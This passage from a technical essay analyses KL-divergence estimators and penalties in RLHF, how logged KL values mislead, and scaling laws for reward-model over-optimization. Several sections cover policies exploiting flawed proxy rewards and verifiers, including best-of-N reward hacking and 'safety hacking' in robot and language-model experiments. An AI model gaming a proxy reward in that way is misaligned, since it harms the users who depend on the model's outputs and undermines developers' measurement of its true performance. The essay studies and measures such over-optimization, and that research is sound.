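| 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

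Close to the reference, k3 is about 36 times less noisy than k1. At 90%, k3 is slightly noisier than k1, and k2 is 23% too low. Schulman found a similar pattern with Gaussians. At a KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3.

For whole responses, k3 can be much worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive movie reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats, averaged over 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. Applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varies so much because of negative reviews, which the original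 model wrote often and the trained model rarely writes. When the trained model does write one, 1/w is enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but an average that depends on rare, huge values will usually come out low anyway.

Their own estimator computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in each sampled response and adds up the results, so only the preceding text is random. The estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1, and in the same test its standard deviation was 0.11. It needs little extra computation because the models produce the full next-token distributions anyway. Amini and colleagues also used it to compute the penalty during training, for 18 models, and trained another 18 with the ordinary estimate. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were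 trained with their estimator.

### An unbiased value can have a biased gradient

To apply a penalty, training needs the gradient of the KL, which describes how the KL changes as the model's weights change. Changing the weights alters both the estimate for each response and the probability of sampling that response. For an unbiased estimator k, Tang and Munos write the two effects as

∇KL = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k·∇log π].

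Training code usually computes only one of the two terms in the gradient of E_π[k], where k is the KL estimate for a sample. If developers put k in the loss, automatic differentiation computes E_π[∇k] and ignores the effect of the weights on sampling. If they subtract k from the reward as a plain number, training follows E_π[k·∇log π] and ignores the change in k itself.

With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero. Since π0 is fixed, ∇k1 = ∇log π, and

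E_π[∇log π] = Σ π·(∇π/π) = ∇Σπ = ∇1 = 0.

In the yes-or-no example, when the probability of "yes" is 90%, raising it changes log π at a rate of 1/0.9, or 1.11, for a sampled "yes" and −1/0.1, or −10, for a sampled "no". The average rate is 0.9·1.11 − 0.1·10 = 0. Individual samples push the policy one way or the other, but on average they do not pull it toward the reference, however large β is. The whole gradient of the KL must then come from how changing the policy changes which answers are sampled, so using k1 in the reward is correct.

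In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The table compares their results with the expected gradient in the yes-or-no example at 90%, where the correct value is log 9, or 2.20. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the policy back toward the reference.

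| Estimator and place | Gradient in the example | Unbiased gradient? | Training of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | No | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 4.44 | No | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, but at 0.05 it did about as well as with no penalty. The paper lists Qwen at β = 0.1 as both stable and unstable. Shah and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from noise in individual samples, which β multiplies.

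With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at every β. Shah and colleagues suggest high bias and variance as the cause, and the example shows how bias could lead to collapse. When the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, k3 is 0.14 for a sampled "yes" and 2.39 for a sampled "no". Training therefore penalizes "no" more, which makes it rarer and moves the policy further from the reference. At 99% the gradient is −44.9, so the push away from the reference grows as the policy drifts.

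k1 in the reward gave better accuracy than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05 the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task. For Llama it was 16% and 4%. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and in a test with Qwen this also beat k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default, though they could not explain the difference in accuracy. Their results are weaker evidence about budgets, because the divergence they tracked across checkpoints was KL(π0‖π), not KL(π‖π0).

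### A penalty on the opposite divergence

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so the stable but biased combination is also a very common one. For a single token, its expected gradient is that of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos give the policy that this penalty leads to:

π(y) = β·π0(y) / (λ − r̂(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the earlier three-response example, with β = 1 and each response treated as one token, this policy produces the overrated string C 62% of the time, compared with 12% under the intended penalty. The mean true reward is 0.14 instead of 0.47, and KL(π‖π0) is 2.2 nats instead of 0.30. The first KL value also exceeds the limit of about 1.1 nats that β = 1 guarantees for the exact optimum under the intended penalty.

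The direction of the KL matters even more for rare behaviors. Raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to 50% takes at least 6.2 nats of KL(π‖π0), and raising it from one in a trillion to 50% takes at least 13.1. The minimum KL(π0‖π), which averages over the reference's responses, is 0.69 nats in both cases, so limiting it gives almost no more protection against the one-in-a-trillion behavior than against the one-in-a-million one.

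The two directions nearly agree when the policy stays close to the reference. In the yes-or-no example at 60%, k3 in the loss has a gradient of 0.417, close to the correct 0.405. Tang and Munos found little practical difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics at β = 0.001. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them, which started out large. The correct token gradient steadily reduced the KL, but k3 in the loss made little progress.

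Even if the gradient for each token is correct, a penalty in the loss that treats tokens separately omits each token's effect on later ones. If an opening word adds only 0.1 nats itself but leads into text that adds another 20, the penalty discourages the word only for the 0.1. To include the later effects, Tang and Munos multiply each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. This reduced the KL faster in the imitation experiment.

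k2 has the opposite problem to k3. Its average is biased, but putting it in the loss gives the correct gradient for a token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the two in an estimator called k3+, which has the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. A run that uses it can log an unbiased number and apply an unbiased token penalty at the same time, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

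### One policy, many KL values

Two logs can contain quite different KL values for the same policy. All the values below are for a policy that answers "yes" 90% of the time, when the original reference does so 50% of the time.

| Quantity in the log | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.37 |
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.51 |
| k1, with log-ratios clipped to ±1 | 0.43 |
| k1, sampling at temperature 0.5 but scoring at 1 | 0.56 |
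| k1, sampling and scoring at temperature 0.5 | 0.63 |
| k1 on samples from an older policy (80% "yes") | 0.15 |
| k3 on the same older samples | 0.59 |
| KL from a reference reset to that older policy | 0.04 |

Papers use the names for the two directions inconsistently, so a report that says only "reverse KL" could mean either. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and Shah and colleagues use the term for KL(π‖π0). Tang and Munos use it for KL(π0‖π), as does *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025).

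Temperature controls how random sampling is. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, so the model users talk to may be further from the reference than the model the developers scored.

Samples often come from an older policy, so averaging over them does not give an average under π. PyTorch's manual page for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the result estimates neither direction of the KL if the tokens were not sampled from π. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's penalty contains this error. They correct it by multiplying each token's k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. This accounts for π_old having chosen the token, but not for it having generated the preceding text. Weighting by the ratio for the whole response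 would correct for both, but Shah and colleagues note that these weights vary enormously for long responses.

Some open-source PPO code has a different error. According to Amini and colleagues, it includes the weight but uses the old policy in the log-ratio, so the average is

E_π[log(π_old/π0)] = KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖π_old).

The logged value is too low by the distance the policy has moved since sampling. In the example, it is 0.33 nats instead of 0.37.

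An inaccurate KL penalty can still stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with samples that were up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty. Adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it, although both have biased gradients on stale samples. Stability alone doesn't show that a penalty kept the policy within a given KL of the reference.

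Logged KL values also differ in how they are averaged over tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 1,900 tokens and a total of 19. The average per response is 14.5 nats. Dividing the combined total by all 2,000 tokens gives 0.0145 nats per token. GRPO's objective averages over the tokens within each response and then across responses, which gives 0.055. Only the average per response estimates the K in the earlier bounds. Recovering it from either of the other figures requires information about the response lengths and, for GRPO's average, how they relate to the log-ratios.

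### A tail that a batch misses

Even an estimate of the right quantity from fresh samples can be badly wrong if a few responses contribute much of the KL. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a log-ratio of 500 nats, perhaps because the policy occasionally generates a long loop of odd text, and the rest average 1 nat. The rare responses add 0.001·500 = 0.5 nats, so the true KL is about 1.5 nats.

A batch of 256 responses has a 0.999^256, or 77%, chance of containing none of the rare responses, in which case its average is about 1 nat. A batch containing one averages about 3 nats. The training curve would stay near 1 with occasional spikes, which a developer might dismiss as noise or remove by plotting the median. Clipping log-ratios at 10 nats would reduce the rare responses' contribution from 0.5 nats to 0.01. In an agent's much longer transcripts, the rare log-ratios might be 5,000 nats instead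 of 500. These transcripts would then contribute 5 nats, and 77% of 256-transcript batches would still contain none of them.

Switching to k3 doesn't help, because 1/w is almost zero for these responses, so k3 is 499 instead of 500. The estimator of Amini and colleagues would help if the whole log-ratio came from one choice of token, because its exact calculation at that position would include the 0.5 nats whether or not the sample contained the rare token. In a more realistic case, both models choose a certain first token once in 1,000 times, and the 500 tokens after it add 1 nat each. The next-token distributions then look identical unless a sample starts with that token, so this estimator misses the tail as often as k1 does.

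More samples help, but they give no upper limit on the KL unless the log-ratios are bounded. A sample of about 3,000 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one of the rare ones. If log-ratios span a range of at most 500 nats, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true KL is no more than 0.5 nats above the average once there are about 1.5 million responses. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem because the budgets built into their silent teachers do not depend on an estimate.

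### What a log would need to contain

To support a claim that a policy stayed within K nats of a reference checkpoint, developers need to identify that checkpoint and measure against it throughout, even if training resets its own reference. They should draw fresh samples from the current policy and log the unclipped log-ratio log(π/π0), in nats, summed over each response. The temperature and other sampling settings should match those in use, and both models' probabilities should be computed under those settings. An average can hide a tail or a few extreme prompts, so the log should also include the number of responses, the largest log-ratios and the average for each prompt. To turn the overall average into an upper limit, developers also need a justified cap on the log-ratios that the sample may have missed.

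If the claim relies on the penalty instead of on measurements, a report must give not only β but also the estimator, where it enters the objective, and how the code handles stale samples. Naming the training library doesn't specify these choices. Three popular libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, each allow several combinations, so Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward in each one.

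Published reports contain parts of this record. For each response, the logging code that Lambert presents subtracts the reference's summed log-probabilities from the policy's. This gives k1 for the whole response, which is the right quantity for a budget. Lambert uses the resulting curve mainly as a diagnostic, since a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Tang and Munos plot reward against whole-response KL, and Amini and colleagues also give sample sizes and standard deviations. Shah and colleagues specify the estimator, where they apply it, β and the temperature, but not the value of KL(π‖π0) at the end of each run. None of them gives an upper limit on the KL that allows for responses missing from the sample. Their figures can show that the average log-ratio was about 10 nats on certain samples, but a budget of 10 nats requires the true average to be no higher than that.

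## Does KL predict when more optimization stops helping?

An accurate KL measures how far a policy has moved, but to set a budget, developers also need to know the KL at which more optimization stops helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes with KL. For a fixed method and reward model, the true reward followed a smooth, predictable curve that rose to a peak and then fell. The same KL corresponded to different true rewards under different methods.

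### Measuring the peak

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored its responses with the gold model. They normalized the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was 0 and the variance was 1.

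With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues fit the coefficients a and b separately for each method, and the values depend on the proxy. They attribute the b term mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

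Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the fit. With a = 1, it is at a KL of 20 nats if b = 0.4 and 106 nats if b = 0.3.

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy at half the peak KL has 95% of the peak gain and one at twice the peak KL has 92%, whatever a and b are. The gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak KL. For best-of-N, the corresponding figures are 91%, 83% and four times. A developer who can locate the peak to within a factor of two therefore loses little of the gain on average.

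Results on a single prompt can differ quite a bit from the average. One riddle in the experiments asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer, about tornadoes, scored −0.34, and the best-of-30,000 answer, about potholes, scored 0.55.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so optimization could go further before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the proxies hardly beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the proxy. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

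Gao and colleagues also tried several KL penalties. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which depended only on the KL the policy had reached. The penalty therefore affected the gold reward much as stopping early would, and if this result holds generally, a developer could get the same benefit by monitoring the KL and stopping at a chosen value. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings, and Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps.

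Collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model in each of k rounds should also move the peak. If a and b stay the same and d adds up across rounds, as Gao and colleagues assume, the gold reward at a given total d increases by b·d·log k. The peak then occurs at k times the d and k² times the KL, so with four rounds it would occur at 16 times the KL. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

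*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, fit about as well, and the two formulas can still give different predictions outside the measured range.

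### A budget based on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as √min(K, log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

In their model, there is a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks a relevant response without knowing anything about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can also use the M comparisons, but its average KL from the reference is at most K. Its gain over the reference then satisfies

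gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit from K is the square-root ceiling derived earlier, which is the smallest value of K/t + tσ²/2 over t > 0. It applies because, under the reference, the chosen response's reward is Gaussian or, if no response is relevant, equal to μ.

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt on average. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot gain more than the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of reward minus μ among the relevant compared responses, or zero if none is positive. Adding up the exponentials for these responses gives

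E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, exp(t·E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, so the gain is at most 4.2σ however large K is. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 4.7σ.

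Aouad and colleagues also give a method that achieves a gain of the same order. It ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. The policy then draws up to exp(K) of the relevant responses at random and returns the best. For large K and M, the gain is about σ·√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). When comparisons are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works nearly as well once M is large.

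The paper concludes that developers should set K near log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimization. In the example, log(pM) is 8 nats. But the method that proves the gain is achievable runs out of ranked responses at log(p√(2M)), or about 2 nats. The theory therefore doesn't determine where between 2 and 8.7 nats the gains end. Even with unlimited data, the two limits on K differ by a factor of two.

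The theory also does not predict that the true reward will fall beyond this point. The proxy in the proof is each response's expected true reward given the data, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. A larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so raising the budget cannot lower the best average reward, proxy or true. The model explains a plateau but not over-optimization, which requires a proxy with errors that the model leaves out.

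### What the experiment tested

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They compared 300 pairs of responses for each of up to 1,000 prompts, so M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 other prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and applied best-of-N or exponential tilting to this fixed pool.

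For each proxy, they found the amount of optimization that gave the highest gold reward, then fitted four functions of M to the gains at these peaks. With accurate labels, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the accurate ones, √log M explained about 95–96%.

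These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The case against log M is weaker, because √log M is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, departing from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the two fits did not differ significantly, and log M fit slightly better when labels were noisy. For the larger proxies with accurate labels, √log M fit significantly better.

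The experiment measured the peak's height but not its location. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to choose the amount of optimization and did not estimate p, so the advice to set K near log(pM) remains untested. They also increased M by adding prompts, so greater prompt variety may explain part of the improvement.

A deployed system would break several of the model's assumptions:

- Rewards would not be independent. If people consistently prefer code that runs, a few comparisons reveal something about millions of responses that nobody compared. The limit from M then no longer applies.
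- Rewards might not be Gaussian. The gold scores in the experiment were skewed toward low values on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. With a heavy upper tail, neither limit on the gain would hold.
- The people making comparisons might share a bias, but the model allows only for random mistakes.
- Developers often choose new comparisons after seeing how the policy behaves, whereas the model fixes the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards.

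Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would limit only the benefit of optimization, not the harm.

### Equal KL does not mean equal risk

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less over-optimization than best-of-N at the same KL. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-N's KL grows only with log N. Best-of-N needs about 8,000 samples to reach a KL of 8 nats, but a PPO run may reach it early. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

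The difference probably comes more from how PPO trains than from its objective. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-N almost reproduces the exact tilted policy when N is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. For uniformly distributed scores, this variant's KL is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues also got similar fits from tilting and best-of-N.

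Even with the same method and the same N, the risk depends on the scorer. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues had a simulated robot sample N possible movements at each decision and carry out the one a verifier scored highest. They introduced errors into the verifier's predictions and counted how often the robot finished its task safely. When the verifier misjudged object positions, success at handing over a soda fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. When it overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, success on a group of tasks near people was 82% at N = 30 and 70% at N = 75.

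These were among the worst cases, and the soda figures come from only ten attempts at each N. Over all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with faulty verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% and 4.5%, respectively. The formula gives the same KL limit for both kinds of verifier, 3.3 nats per decision at N = 75, or about 133 nats over a 40-decision episode.

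Filtering out unsafe options first does not solve the problem if the filter makes mistakes. Khattar and colleagues tested a rule that considered only movements the verifier predicted to be safe. As N rose from 5 to 75, the number of unsafe movements it chose rose from 95 to 161. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the same risk for language models. If one in 1,000 responses that pass a filter is unsafe and the reward model scores those highest, best-of-100 returns an unsafe response 9.5% of the time.

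Changing how the system selects among the same N responses can also remove the peak. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse as N grew, while a more pessimistic selection rule kept improving.

KL better predicts a different harm, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts this forgetting for both reinforcement learning and supervised training. In a small image-classification experiment, plotting forgetting against KL gave a single curve for both methods. This is plausible because forgetting is a change from the original model, whereas proxy exploitation also depends on where the proxy is wrong. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, methods and datasets. In its comparison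 of two kinds of supervised training, a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

### Why the peak depends on direction

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) explains over-optimization geometrically. It represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the average reward a linear function of those frequencies. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. Eventually some action's probability reaches 0 or 1, and the policy has to turn and follow the boundary, where the true reward may fall.

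Suppose a policy makes two yes-or-no choices, with probabilities x and y of "yes", both starting at 0.5. The proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. Training raises x twice as fast as y until x = 1 and y = 0.75, which raises the true reward from 0.5 to 1.25. After that only y can increase, and the true reward falls to 1. The true reward therefore peaks at a KL of 0.82 nats from the starting policy. But a policy with x = 0.75 and y = 1 has the same KL, and its true reward is 0.5, the same as at the start.

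Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below the proxy's steepest possible slope times sin θ, where θ is the largest plausible angle between the two rewards. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees, so the rule stops training at the peak. In simulations with small, randomly generated tasks, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the rule prevented every such fall. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on task type and size. The rule requires an upper limit on θ, and KL does not provide this information about the proxy's error.

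Best-of-N shows the same dependence on where the errors are. Suppose the reference's responses are ranked from 0 to 1 by proxy reward, and the true reward equals the rank except in the top share s, where it is 0. The mean true reward is N/(N+1)·(1−s)^(N+1), which peaks near N = 1/√s.

| Share overrated | Best N | KL at best N (nats) | True reward at best N | True reward at N = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
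| 5% | 4 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 2.47 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.001% | 316 | 4.76 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At N = 31, the KL is 2.47 nats in every row. This N is the best choice when 0.1% of responses are overrated, but when 5% are overrated, it gives a true reward far below the reference's 0.45.

Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded true reward, the mean true reward under best-of-N can change direction at most once as N grows. This holds if the true reward rises with proxy rank and then falls, but not in general. For example, if the true reward at rank u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the mean rises to 0.55 at N = 4, falls to 0.45 at N = 26, and climbs to 0.92 at N = 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first fall would miss most of the possible gain.

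### Choosing K by measurement

KL alone cannot locate the peak, so developers have to measure the true reward or something close to it. Khalaf and colleagues do this with a one-time calibration. They score a sample of the reference model's responses with both the proxy and a more reliable judge, estimate how the judge's score varies with proxy rank, and solve for the best N. For softened best-of-N, they solve for the temperature at which the covariance between true reward and proxy rank is zero.

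The experiments tested this on proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model as the judge. Where the true reward rose and then fell, calibration found the peak. Some proxies disagreed with the judge throughout, and for those the best policy was the reference itself, with a KL of zero.

However, a calibration sample can miss rare errors, just as a sample used to estimate σ can. If the calibration sample contained none of the overrated responses in the last row of the table, developers would find no peak and no reason to stop increasing N. They therefore need to keep checking the selected responses as they raise N.

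The size of the gradient during training may be another warning sign. In one mathematics run with a language model as the judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow sharply as the true reward collapsed.
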